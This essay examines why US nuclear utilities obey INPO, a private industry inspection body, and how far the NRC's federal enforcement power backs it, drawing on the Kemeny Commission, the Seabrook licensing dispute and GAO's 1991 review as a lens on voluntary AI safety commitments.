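# Federal regulation as the backstop behind INPO, and what stands behind voluntary AI commitments

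## INPO, the NRC and the powers each holds

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private, non-profit organisation in Atlanta that inspects US commercial nuclear power plants. The utilities that own the plants founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and they still fund it and supply nearly all of its board. INPO has no legal power over them. That power belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, writes the safety rules and penalises companies that break them. Even so, every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the country has continuously maintained its INPO membership. Members open their control rooms to INPO's teams, share their operating data and are expected to correct any problems the teams find.

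How far that obedience depends on the NRC also matters for AI, because the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made voluntary safety commitments, which are public promises that no law requires them to make. A backstop is government power that comes into play if an industry's self-regulation fails. It is easy to identify one for nuclear power, but much less clear what it would be for AI.

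### Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission

On 28 March 1979, equipment malfunctioned at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant near Middletown, Pennsylvania. The failures were fairly minor, but the operators misread the situation and did not keep the emergency cooling system running, and the reactor suffered severe damage. Most of the radiation stayed inside the plant. Two weeks later President Carter set up a twelve-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident.

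The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, or Kemeny Commission, reported at the end of October 1979. It agreed with earlier investigators that operator error had turned a small incident into a serious accident, but thought this explained little. The operators' training had prepared them for normal running but not for an accident in which several small things went wrong together. Their written procedures were so confusing that operators could read them as instructions to do the wrong thing. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, with no system for suppressing the unimportant ones, and no instrument showed directly that the cooling water was turning to steam.

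Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that supplied the reactor system, wrote a memorandum about an earlier incident in which operators had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed. The NRC had handled a September 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio no better. Its published account, headed "valve malfunction," left out that operators had interrupted the emergency injection of water.

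The report's view of regulation is the part most relevant to INPO. Kemeny and his colleagues thought that the NRC's rules had grown so long and complicated that utilities, suppliers and the agency itself put immense effort into compliance and came to equate it with safety. For example, according to *Energy* in Time magazine, the training programme for control room operators at Three Mile Island had met the NRC's standards, which the Kemeny Commission found "shallow". More rules of the same sort would not obviously have helped.

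The commission therefore asked for a stronger regulator and for industry self-policing to supplement it, not replace it. The government agency was to have a single administrator, stricter requirements for the companies that run plants, substantial penalties for failing to report safety information, and written criteria for revoking a licence. Because meeting a regulation does not guarantee safety, the commission told the industry that it must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". This meant setting standards for management and operating practice, having the plants independently evaluated, and systematically collecting and studying operating experience from all of them.

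The commission suggested INPO as a possible vehicle for this, since it already existed. Utility executives had settled on the idea of creating it in April and May of 1979. William Lee, the chairman of INPO's board, explained their reasoning to the NRC commissioners at a public meeting in March 1980 (transcribed in the NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). He said the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation" and had learned that this was a mistake. By then, 54 of some 64 eligible utilities had paid their share of INPO's first budget of $11 million, and none had refused. The board had considered 107 candidates for president and chosen Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*. INPO had 36 people, planned to grow to 200, and had carried out one pilot inspection.

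### What INPO does

INPO has 22 member companies, a budget of about $110 million and roughly 375 staff. Utilities lend it about a third of its technical staff, usually for 18 to 24 months. These figures come from a chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. INPO wrote the chapter itself, so it is a good guide to INPO's procedures but a weaker one to how well they work.

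INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. In a full evaluation, a team of 18 to 25 experienced people reviews operations, maintenance, engineering, chemistry, fire protection, training and several other areas. The team watches crews handle simulated emergencies and, where it can, observes real work such as refuelling, then compares what it sees with written performance objectives and criteria. Full evaluations follow the programme of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), INPO's international counterpart. Since 2021 INPO has also made a smaller visit midway between full evaluations, with a team whose size depends on the plant's performance. INPO gives the plant an overall mark from 1 to 5, and the utility's chief executive hears the results at an exit meeting.

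INPO's second large job is training. The National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which works through INPO but makes its own decisions, examines each utility's training programmes and renews their accreditation every six years. It can also put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The Kemeny Commission had wanted the federal agency to accredit the institutions that train operators, but the work went to an industry body instead.

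INPO also collects reports of operating events, which is the most direct answer to the memorandum that led to no action. Members must share an event within a set time, as short as six INPO business days for the most urgent category. INPO's analysts screen these reports and issue INPO Event Reports at four levels. Levels 3 and 4 are for information only, while Levels 1 and 2 carry recommendations, and INPO describes compliance with them as mandatory. Its teams check at the next evaluation whether the plant has acted on the recommendations.

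"Mandatory" here means required as a condition of membership. An INPO finding, which INPO has usually called an "area for improvement", is a judgement that some part of a plant's work falls short of INPO's objectives, not that anyone has broken the law. INPO expects members to address every finding, but a report by Congress's auditors, GAO's *NRC's Relationship with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), notes that INPO does not prescribe how.

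Few people outside the utility see INPO's findings. A copy of the evaluation report goes to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own collectively, and the results affect what a member pays for cover. In 1991 the NRC required its inspectors at each plant to read the reports, but they could not keep them or base regulatory action on them. INPO tells other utilities about the general lessons and withholds the details that concern a particular plant. It releases none of this to the public, although Wilkinson told the NRC in 1980 that the results would be written up and become part of the public record. By the time of the GAO review, INPO officials argued that plant staff would be less candid if the reports were public, and that a utility under public criticism would go back to doing only what the rules required. They may well be right, but outsiders have to take much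 of INPO's record on trust as a result.

INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant. If a member ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive takes it up with the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, with the member's board of directors. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO's staff also alert a utility when they find a breach of federal regulations, and if the utility does not report the breach to the NRC, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

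### What the NRC does

The NRC's authority rests on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Congress created the agency in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which broke up the Atomic Energy Commission to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. The Kemeny Commission found that some of the promotional attitude persisted at the NRC.

A company needs an operating licence from the NRC to run a nuclear plant. The law leaves the utility with the primary responsibility for safety, but the NRC sets the conditions. It writes regulations that bind every licensee, sends inspectors to check compliance and keeps resident inspectors at the plants. It can issue notices of violation, levy fines and, ultimately, keep a reactor shut. After Three Mile Island it proposed to fine the plant's operator $155,000, then the legal maximum. It can also quickly change how operators run their plants. On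 5 April 1979, eight days after the accident, it required every plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor to rewrite its procedures so that at least two of the main coolant pumps would stay on if emergency injection started while they were running. In July it required the plants to shut the pumps off instead.

The NRC and INPO look at many of the same things, but their standards differ, largely because they serve different purposes. Every licensee must be able to meet a legal rule, and an inspector must be able to show when a licensee has not met it, so NRC inspectors check specific areas against specific federal requirements. Wilkinson wanted INPO's benchmarks to reflect the best performance found at any plant. A regulation written that way would put most of the industry in breach on the day it took effect, but such benchmarks can work as advice from colleagues, and they can rise whenever the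 best plants improve. Wilkinson also had a Navy man's distrust of minimum standards, believing that a manager who asks for 90% will not even get 90%.

INPO can also look into matters that are hard to write into a regulation, such as the quality of a plant's leadership. Although plants are free not to join INPO, the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called its process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). However, he was also using the industry's safety record to justify cutting the NRC's own inspections.

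The NRC and INPO coordinate their work through memoranda of agreement. Under these agreements, they exchange some documents, the NRC uses operating data that INPO collects, and NRC staff may watch an INPO evaluation if the plant consents. The 1988 version also had the NRC consult INPO's event reports before issuing certain notices. But the memoranda are not legally binding, as GAO pointed out, and they give INPO none of the NRC's powers. A utility that defies INPO is not breaking an agreement with the government.

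### General and targeted threats

A utility that does badly in an INPO evaluation may have broken no law, and the public will probably never hear about it. Correcting the problem may cost a great deal of money, yet the worst INPO can do by itself is suspend the utility's voluntary membership. Why, then, do utilities comply?

If government helps explain INPO's influence over utilities, it could do so through a general threat or a targeted one. A general threat is the prospect of harsher rules for the whole industry. This was easy to imagine in 1979, when a presidential commission called for a new agency and stricter standards, and utilities could reasonably think that a credible INPO would make Washington less likely to go further. A targeted threat is the prospect of government action against one company or plant. The managers of a badly run plant would worry that the weaknesses INPO had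 found would sooner or later bring them a fine, or an order from the NRC to stay shut.

The distinction matters because the two threats affect different companies. New rules would burden every utility, including those that had done what INPO asked, so a single company might ignore INPO and hope that the others' good conduct kept Congress from acting. A shutdown order falls on the company at fault. If utilities obey INPO mainly because they fear new rules, their obedience should weaken more or less everywhere when the politics of nuclear power turn friendly. If they obey mainly because they fear a shutdown, their obedience should depend on whether the NRC is able and willing to act against the particular plant that INPO is worried about, and whether that plant's managers believe it is.

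## Two explanations of why utilities obey INPO

Utilities may comply with INPO because they fear government action, or because of pressure from their own industry. If the second explanation is right, a utility would fix the problems INPO finds even if the federal government took no interest, because its fellow utilities and their shared insurer can make refusal very expensive. Anyone hoping to copy INPO needs to know which explanation is right, because an industry can create peer pressure on its own but only the government can set up a regulator.

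### The case for federal power

The federal explanation starts from what the utilities stood to lose after Three Mile Island. In the slides for a talk, *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (2011), Mike Wallace, a former vice chairman of the utility Constellation Energy, counted about 100 cancelled plants and 32 years without a new licence. Companies that had already spent billions on reactors had good reason to fear what Congress and the NRC might do next. Political scientists call this kind of influence the shadow of hierarchy, in which private bodies make and keep rules partly because the state might otherwise step in.

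A general threat like that can explain why utilities founded INPO and paid for it. It does much less to explain why a particular utility would spend millions of dollars correcting a weakness that breaks no rule. Explaining that spending requires a threat targeted at that utility.

Suppose an INPO team finds that a plant lets repairs to its backup pumps wait for months. The plant complies with the NRC's regulations, and the finding is confidential. But if the pumps later fail when the plant needs them, the utility will have to report the event to the NRC, whose inspectors will want to know what else is overdue. The utility can then expect a violation, a fine or, in a bad enough case, a shutdown. It could have avoided this by doing what INPO asked.

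INPO can also involve the NRC on its own initiative. The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the commission's report, describes four formal meetings a year between INPO and the NRC. INPO does not share its grades at these meetings, but it notifies the agency when it discovers serious problems at a specific plant.

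The NRC's resident inspectors also have to read INPO's evaluations. They may not base regulatory action on a report, but if it raises a question that could substantially affect safety in the short term, they can, with the regional administrator's agreement, ask the utility what it has done about the problem. Most managers would want to have acted on it by then.

On this argument, an INPO warning predicts trouble with federal regulators, and a sensible manager acts on it to avoid that trouble. NRC staff give these predictions some credit. Michael King, the agency's executive director for operations, said at a March 2026 conference session, transcribed as the NRC's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), that INPO had at times picked up declining performance before the NRC did, at plants that still met every requirement.

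Inspectors' reading of INPO evaluations is the weakest link between INPO and the NRC. In 1990 and 1991, GAO asked NRC staff for cases in which an inspector's reading of an evaluation had led the agency to follow up a safety concern, and they could not name any. They said that INPO's findings were very general and that resident inspectors usually knew about the serious problems already. The NRC began requiring inspectors to read the reports only in August 1990, after a congressional subcommittee complained that the agency had licensed the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire for full power without reviewing certain INPO reports. By then INPO already had a good deal of authority in the industry.

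The absence of cases is consistent with the federal explanation, because an effective threat would make utilities fix problems before anyone had to follow up. But it is equally consistent with inspectors ignoring the reports. The argument would be better without this link and based on the pumps instead, since the NRC doesn't need to read INPO's report if it will eventually notice the same neglect anyway. The argument does require that the NRC will notice and that managers expect it to.

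There is also some evidence from two industries where the government stood back, both described in *Changing Business as Usual*. From 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme, and in 2008 its chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". When political opposition blocked regulation of coal ash, the toxic residue of coal-fired power stations, electric utilities adopted a voluntary plan for managing the ash and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 an earthen dam in eastern Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also runs nuclear plants and is a member of INPO.

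So the same company took part in a strong system of self-regulation where it had a federal regulator and a weak one where it did not. This suggests that the regulator mattered, but the two systems also differed in other ways. Coal ash had no equivalent of INPO, with inspection teams, grades and an insurer that took the grades into account, and a coal ash spill in Tennessee does not threaten to close every coal plant in the country.

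### The case for pressure inside the industry

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) was the first in-depth account of how the nuclear industry changed after Three Mile Island, and its title has become the usual shorthand for the industry explanation. Officials told Rees that before the accident each utility behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards the companies drew together, in his words, "in reaction to a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". Rees gives the NRC its own chapter beside INPO's, but he calls the system that emerged "communitarian regulation", meaning that a community regulates its own members.

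The public does not distinguish between one company's reactors and another's, so a badly run plant in one state endangers the business of a well-run plant in another. INPO still makes this argument. Jeff Place, its executive vice president for industry strategy, told Camacho that the entire industry was at risk if the nuclear community did not "come together in whole".

A utility that could be ruined by an accident at another company's plant has reason to worry about that company. The same risk gives it less reason to spend money on its own plant, because it bears the full cost of its improvements but shares the benefit with the whole industry. The industry explanation therefore has to show how companies' worry about each other becomes pressure on each company to improve, and INPO has built several mechanisms for this purpose.

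INPO's best-known form of peer pressure is an annual meeting of chief executives. As *Changing Business as Usual* described it in 2011, INPO's president took the heads of all 26 nuclear utilities into a private room and told them the grade of every site, from 1 for the best to 5 for the worst. About 40% of sites had a 1, another 40 to 50% a 2, and 10 to 15% a 3 or 4. The head of a company with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1 in front of the whole conference, and a former chief nuclear officer compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award. Another executive said the meeting got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes the session as a forced ranking from best to worst.

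Chief executives can not only disapprove but also lend staff to a struggling plant. The people INPO borrows to judge a control room often run one at their own plants. According to Wallace, INPO's complaints to a company's board can lead to a change of executive leadership.

Insurance adds a financial penalty. The utilities' shared insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes INPO's ratings into account in its premiums and requires the plants it covers to be active members of INPO. A company that left would have to notify the insurer promptly and show how it would obtain equivalent oversight. The oil spill commission thought that the insurer's board would quickly discuss withdrawing the company's cover. This is probably the most serious penalty available within the industry, but it is untested because no company has ever tried to leave.

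Jack Devanney, an engineer and a fierce critic of the NRC, takes the insurance argument furthest. He starts with the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law that caps plant owners' liability after an accident and makes all of them contribute to the cost of a large one. In his telling, Three Mile Island made the utilities realise that the Act had turned them into one another's insurers, which he calls a "suicide pact". They set up INPO at once, though no law or executive order required it, and staffed it with experienced plant operators who knew where to look for trouble. He thinks that if the NRC disappeared tomorrow, the plants would be run no worse, because INPO would not allow it.

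Devanney's evidence for this is thin. He is right that plant performance improved a great deal after INPO arrived. Wallace reports that a typical plant's output rose from 63% of its capacity in the 1980s to 91% thirty years later, while automatic emergency shutdowns fell from seven a year to none. But the NRC was also rewriting its rules and expanding its inspections after 1979, so we can't tell from the improvement which body caused it, and Devanney himself attributes much of the early rise in output to growing demand for electricity. He also reports that the manager of a university research reactor outside INPO feared his insurance inspectors more than the NRC's, and used to plant a harmless error in his paperwork so that the NRC inspector would have something to find.

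In the comments under Devanney's essay, a reader who had spent more than 30 years dealing with federal regulators recalled that his plant "would bend over backwards to please INPO" but would fight the NRC when it thought it was right. This attitude is probably common. However, a utility can contest an NRC violation through formal procedures and has no comparable way to appeal an INPO grade. Utilities may well argue more with the NRC because it gives them a hearing, whichever body they fear more.

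INPO's leaders tend to favour the industry explanation too. James Ellis, a retired admiral who used to run INPO, listed five reasons for its success in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), the slides of a Stanford talk: the engagement of chief executives, an exclusive focus on nuclear safety, industry support, accountability and independence. Wallace had given the same five reasons four years earlier. The NRC appears in them only as something INPO must be independent of. The abstract of Ellis's talk, published by CISAC as *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, credits the industry's leaders with having "ceded significant authorities" to INPO. These people know the system from the inside, but they also have an interest in describing INPO as the industry's own achievement.

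Their fuller accounts are more complicated. Ellis's slides mention an "ultimatum" that made membership mandatory in practice. Wallace says that some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and that the industry responded with a review by senior executives that gave INPO more authority. The utilities' fates had been tied together since March 1979, so a shared fate was evidently not enough by itself to make them obey.

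Following INPO's advice may also be good for business. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs a plant roughly $10 million. In 1998 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect on the plants and concluded that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. A utility that believes this needs no threat to follow most of INPO's recommendations. The disagreement between the federal and industry explanations is about the remaining recommendations, where the correction is expensive, the benefit is uncertain and the managers think INPO is wrong.

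### Observations that would separate them

Both kinds of pressure usually push a US utility with a licensed plant in the same direction, so telling them apart requires cases where one is weak or absent.

| Situation | If federal power does the work | If industry pressure does the work |
|---|---|---|
| The NRC is passive for some years | Utilities put off expensive INPO findings, especially at weak plants | Utilities keep correcting them |
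| A reactor company is not yet under NRC oversight | It waits to join INPO until the NRC's rules reach it | It joins early, because any accident would hurt it |
| INPO's counterparts work in countries with other regulators | Their force varies with the strength of the regulator | They have about the same force everywhere |
| INPO criticises a plant that meets every NRC rule | The plant does only what it needs to stay out of trouble | The plant corrects the weakness anyway |

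The 1980s are the obvious period to look for a passive NRC. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a watchdog group's report, found that since 1984 the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues by deciding to require nothing of the plants. In 1985 an NRC commissioner accused the commission's majority of being "so eager to stymie its own ability" to do its job. Yet INPO's authority grew in these years, after the early resistance that Wallace describes. If the NRC really was passive, that growth looks like good evidence for the industry explanation.

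POGO's evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because POGO was making a case against the NRC. A decision to require nothing can mean that the agency ignored a problem or that its analysis showed the remedy was not worth the cost. More importantly, POGO's figures concern rules for the whole industry, and an agency reluctant to write new rules may still be willing to close a plant. The NRC closed Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, after INPO had complained about the plant for more than two years. So the threat of new rules may have weakened in the 1980s while the threat of closing a particular plant remained. The record of that decade counts against the idea that utilities obeyed INPO only to head off new regulations, but it is little evidence of whether they feared for their licences.

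New reactor companies are weak evidence for the federal explanation. Of nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to another told Camacho that it was too early to commit before the company understood how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. But most of these companies also face little pressure from the industry, because they have no operating plant, no seat among the chief executives and no policy with the utilities' insurer.

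Comparing INPO with the World Association of Nuclear Operators has a similar flaw. Companies in different countries answer to different regulators, but they also have less reason than US utilities to care what the others think, and they do not all have the same insurer. If international inspections carry less force, any of these differences could be the reason.

Plants that already comply with the law perhaps provide the most useful of these tests, because they are so common. In 2011 some 80 to 90% of sites had a grade of 1 or 2, and for most of them the NRC was a distant threat. If utilities obeyed INPO only out of fear of the NRC, a plant with a 2 would have little reason to work for a 1. Judging by the dinner and the talk of Academy Awards, executives do care about the difference. Lower premiums and fewer shutdowns give them further reasons to improve. But INPO keeps its findings confidential,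 so nobody outside can check how often a compliant plant made an expensive correction that it could have avoided.

### Peer pressure for most plants, federal power for holdouts

Both explanations could be right about different plants. The opinion of other executives, insurance and the practical value of INPO's advice may be enough for most utilities most of the time, while federal power matters for the few whose managers do not believe INPO or do not care what their colleagues think. Those managers may not much fear the worst INPO can do by itself, which is to suspend a voluntary membership. At Peach Bottom, the NRC ordered the shutdown, and the industry's condemnation of the company's recovery plan then helped force out several top executives.

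People close to INPO say things that fit this. Ellis calls self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient". Robert Willard, INPO's current chief executive, told the 2026 session, with the NRC's chair beside him, that the industry believes in a strong, independent regulator because "it benefits us". Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010) reported that William Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, wanted a body like INPO for offshore drilling, but one "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority". His commission agreed with the Kemeny Commission that self-policing should supplement government, not replace it.

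The combined view also has to allow for the government's part in creating the industry's own pressures. Price-Anderson, the foundation of Devanney's argument, is an act of Congress. NRC regulations require the owner of a power reactor to carry insurance for stabilising and cleaning up the site after an accident, which is much of why losing cover would be so serious. The belief that one accident hurts every utility also rests partly on how governments react. Three Mile Island hurt other utilities through lost public confidence and through the new federal requirements that followed. Germany closed its reactors after an accident in Japan. If the NRC disappeared tomorrow, as Devanney imagines, the chief executives would still have some reason to worry about their worst colleague, but probably less than they do now.

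More federal power would not necessarily make INPO stronger, though. *Is self-regulation possible?* (1982), written when INPO was new, warned that the NRC's increasingly prescriptive rules were shifting responsibility for safety from the utilities to the agency. It proposed arranging incentives so that safe operation was clearly in a utility's own interest. If the NRC opened an enforcement case over every INPO finding, the federal threat behind INPO would be at its greatest, but plant staff would have a strong reason to tell INPO's teams as little as possible. The arrangement described by the combined view works best if the NRC mostly holds back from using its enforcement power. How much it should hold back is a difficult question, and the answer has changed over time. Willard said that INPO was not very open with the NRC when he arrived about 13 years earlier and is much more open now about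 how it sees the industry's performance.

Because the combined view allows for both kinds of pressure, it could be made to fit almost any outcome, so it needs to make predictions that can be tested. It predicts that if the NRC stopped paying attention, most plants would carry on much as before, because their executives would still face one another every November. Problems would build up at the few plants whose managers were already resisting INPO, and the industry's average performance could keep improving in the meantime. Evidence against the view would include a determined holdout that the other utilities persuaded to comply without the NRC's help, or a large number of well-run plants that neglected INPO's findings once the NRC stopped paying attention.

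## The view that relying on INPO weakened public regulation

Around 1990 a number of critics argued that INPO's work was replacing the NRC's rather than adding to it. They thought the NRC had handed part of its job to a private body that the utilities pay for, and that the public could not see how well that body was doing it. If they were right, the backstop behind INPO was weakening as INPO grew.

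### The critics' case

In January 1984, the Critical Mass Energy Project of Public Citizen, the consumer group that Ralph Nader founded, asked the NRC for documents on how INPO reported to the agency. William Dircks (1984), the NRC's executive director for operations, released most of the papers on his final list but withheld 18 in whole or in part.

On 14 March 1990 Nader and Robert Pollard of the Union of Concerned Scientists made this argument to a House subcommittee. Multinational Monitor's *Seabrook* (1990), which is sympathetic to the critics, reports their view that the public was losing out because a "self-interested industry group" was regulating nuclear safety in place of a federal agency, and because it was doing so in secret.

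Local groups made the same complaint. Senator Alfonse D'Amato (1990) forwarded to the NRC a letter from Retire Nine Mile One, a coalition worried about the safety of a reactor in upstate New York. The group accepted that an organisation may keep its internal evaluations confidential. But it believed INPO's inspections were replacing the NRC's, and that the public should therefore be able to read them as it could the NRC's.

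This argument is reasonable if the NRC did less because INPO did more. If INPO's inspections only added to the NRC's, the public lost nothing by being unable to read INPO's reports.

### What the NRC left to INPO

Some of the evidence is in papers that Dircks released, which show INPO resisting NRC checks on work it offered to do for utilities. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required every utility to study malfunctions at other plants as well as its own. INPO and another industry body offered to screen the reports for everyone. The NRC's staff were willing to count this towards the requirement, but they wanted to audit the screening from time to time, as they did with contractors that performed safety work for utilities. INPO objected that it was neither a contractor nor a licensee, and that the NRC could judge the process by its results. In June 1981 the staff were still looking for a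 way to confirm that the screening worked.

In a 1986 memorandum, James Taylor, then the NRC's head of inspection and enforcement, told regional managers that the Commission had also put off new rules in several areas because the industry was acting on its own. These included maintenance, training, reporting of equipment failures and limiting workers' exposure to radiation. The NRC (1990) later sent the memorandum to Representative Edward Markey. In each area, the industry used INPO's evaluations to make sure that utilities kept their promises. This is deference, a regulator's choice to accept a private body's work in place of some rule or inspection of its own. Nader and Pollard thought that by deferring on training the NRC had also failed to do what Congress had asked, and Public Citizen took that complaint to court.

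Critics pointed above all to the memorandum of agreement that the NRC and INPO signed in October 1988. In an appendix on inspections, included in the copy filed with D'Amato's letter, the NRC agreed to recognise INPO's evaluations and, in areas it considered appropriate, to minimise its own appraisals that duplicated them. Part of the purpose was to "lessen the burden imposed on the industry". The agreement to do this depended on INPO's programme continuing to succeed and on the NRC being able to review it effectively.

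The appendix also limited the NRC's response to INPO's findings. Since INPO had its own system for getting members to correct problems, the NRC would mainly pursue potentially significant safety problems for which it had "no other reasonable alternative" in meeting its legal responsibilities. In 1986, when the same wording was already in use, Taylor explained that in practice the NRC would not systematically check whether a utility had corrected an INPO finding properly or on time.

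Under another clause, the NRC would treat violations of federal rules found through an INPO evaluation as if the utility had found them itself. Its chairman, Kenneth Carr, explained the result in a letter to Representative Peter Kostmayer (NRC, 1990). The NRC would not cite a violation if it did not indicate a significant safety problem and the utility had agreed to correct it within a reasonable time. The aim was to encourage utilities to look for their own faults instead of waiting for an inspector to find them.

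INPO could therefore protect a utility from the regulator in a limited sense. If INPO found a minor breach before the NRC did, the utility could fix it without receiving a violation. But the utility had the same protection if its own auditors found the breach, and it lost that protection if it refused to fix the problem. Federal enforcement policy thus gave managers a reason to cooperate with INPO.

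Multinational Monitor went further and claimed that the memorandum "effectively transferred" many of the NRC's inspection responsibilities to INPO. That is an overstatement, because the agreement let the NRC depart from any of the terms whenever it thought this necessary, with no more than a courtesy warning to INPO. The NRC did, however, state in writing that it intended to do less of some kinds of inspection because INPO was doing them.

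### The Seabrook reports

The dispute became public over the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. On 1 March 1990 the Commission decided to license the plant for full power, after years of opposition from Massachusetts, which considered it impossible to evacuate the nearby beaches in an emergency. Nader and Pollard testified two weeks later and brought INPO's confidential reports on the plant.

In late 1989 INPO had found, among other things, that maintenance workers and radioactive waste technicians were inadequately trained, that staff continued to ignore procedures, and that some permanent equipment was missing from the plant's drawings. Several check valves, which stop water from flowing backwards, had failed, yet the plant had no effective programme for maintaining them. The utility had agreed to make corrections but planned to finish some only after the plant was licensed. Its review of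 the check valves' design would not be complete until April 1991.

Markey asked Carr whether he had read the reports. "I don't have any requirement to look at those reports," Carr replied. According to a letter Markey (1990) sent him later that year, Carr also said that there were some 110 plants and "no way in the world" that the NRC had enough people to read every inspection report on them.

The next day, NRC staff spent a total of 39 hours reading the Seabrook reports, found nothing in them to change the agency's conclusion, and issued the licence. Kostmayer, who had chaired the hearing, wrote for the House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs (1990) that he had "no choice but to question the thoroughness of your review". He noted that before the hearing the staff had reviewed only two of INPO's reports on Seabrook, both several years old. Carr answered that the NRC had already known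 about the weaknesses in the plant's programmes. But he declined to match INPO's findings with the NRC's own because, he said, they were never intended to correspond. He added that the staff had reached their conclusion through reviews, meetings and phone calls that they had not separately documented. The staff read one more INPO report, about a 1987 visit, the day after they issued the licence.

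So nobody outside the NRC could verify that it already knew about the problems. But the NRC had inspected the plant extensively. James Taylor (1990), by then executive director for operations, told Senator Alan Cranston that it had spent more than 30,000 hours on field inspections at Seabrook, including over 3,000 between May and December 1989.

The critics also made two complaints that are hard to reconcile: that the NRC let INPO do its inspecting, and that the NRC did not read what INPO found. Both could be true only if the NRC had cut its own inspections because it trusted INPO, without looking at INPO's results. The inspection hours make that hard to believe of Seabrook, where the evidence suggests that the NRC did its own inspections and took little interest in INPO's.

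Multinational Monitor and Retire Nine Mile One also quoted a sentence from an internal INPO memorandum, which warned that publishing the reports might lead to "public and/or political pressure" on the NRC to take regulatory action over what INPO had found. Neither gave the memorandum's author, its date or much of its context. Both took the sentence as an admission that secrecy protected utilities from the NRC. It could equally reflect INPO's publicly stated position that it could not do its work if its findings were used for enforcement. On either reading, someone at INPO believed that the reports contained findings that would interest a regulator.

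### What GAO found

Kostmayer and Markey asked GAO, Congress's auditing agency, to investigate. Between June 1990 and February 1991, GAO staff worked at the headquarters of the NRC and INPO. They examined the INPO documents in the NRC's files, interviewed officials of both bodies, and read the memoranda and the relevant hearings and court cases.

GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. This is significant evidence against the critics' view, but it came mostly from the files and testimony of the NRC and INPO, the two organisations under suspicion. GAO did not visit a sample of plants to compare what each body's inspectors had looked at.

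GAO did find that the NRC had deferred to INPO in two smaller matters. The first was the information notice, a public document in which the NRC warns utilities about a problem that may affect several plants. The NRC was issuing about 90 of these a year, but in about 12 cases over two years its staff decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the industry. In February 1990, for example, the staff were planning a notice about relief valves with incorrect settings, but dropped it when INPO sent out a report on the same valves. Utilities still got the warning, but the public did not because INPO's reports were confidential, although the NRC's files of individual events remained open. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had done, and the agency complied, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), an online summary of the review.

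The other matter was the NRC's Performance Appraisal Team inspections, in which six to ten experienced inspectors examined how well a plant's managers controlled its work. The teams visited three plants in the 1979 fiscal year, five in 1980 and ten in 1981. In 1982 the NRC reduced the programme to between three and six inspections a year because INPO was doing similar evaluations, which NRC staff considered more comprehensive. These visits were few compared with the roughly 6,000 other inspections the NRC made each year. But one of their purposes was to judge how effective INPO was, so the NRC was also cutting back its means of checking the body it was deferring to.

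It is not clear how much safety was lost. A Performance Appraisal Team inspected the Davis-Besse plant in the summer of 1984 but did not detect the potential for a series of equipment failures that soon disabled the system supplying water to the steam generators. The NRC then replaced these inspections with detailed examinations of individual safety systems, in which inspectors examined management only when they found a fault in the equipment.

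GAO's review did not settle the argument. In 1993 Public Citizen compared a set of confidential INPO reports with the NRC's public ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* reported its conclusion that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor published some of the problems in INPO's files, which ranged from rusted components to unrealistic emergency exercises. Some mismatch is expected because INPO holds plants to a higher standard. Ivan Selin, Carr's successor, also pointed out that each INPO report comes from a single intensive assessment lasting about two weeks, so its results are likely to differ from the NRC's ratings. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the public could not see some problems than that the NRC failed to inspect them.

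The deferred rules may be better evidence for the critics than anything GAO examined. GAO found no sign that INPO had improper access to the NRC's rule-making, but it did not examine whether the NRC should have written the rules it had put off. The NRC did, however, use INPO's reports to check whether holding off was working. In a 1986 memorandum, Taylor told regional staff to look in the reports for signs that a utility was not responding in the areas where the Commission had deferred rules. If staff were seriously concerned, headquarters could raise the matter with INPO and the utility's management.

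### Candour and enforcement

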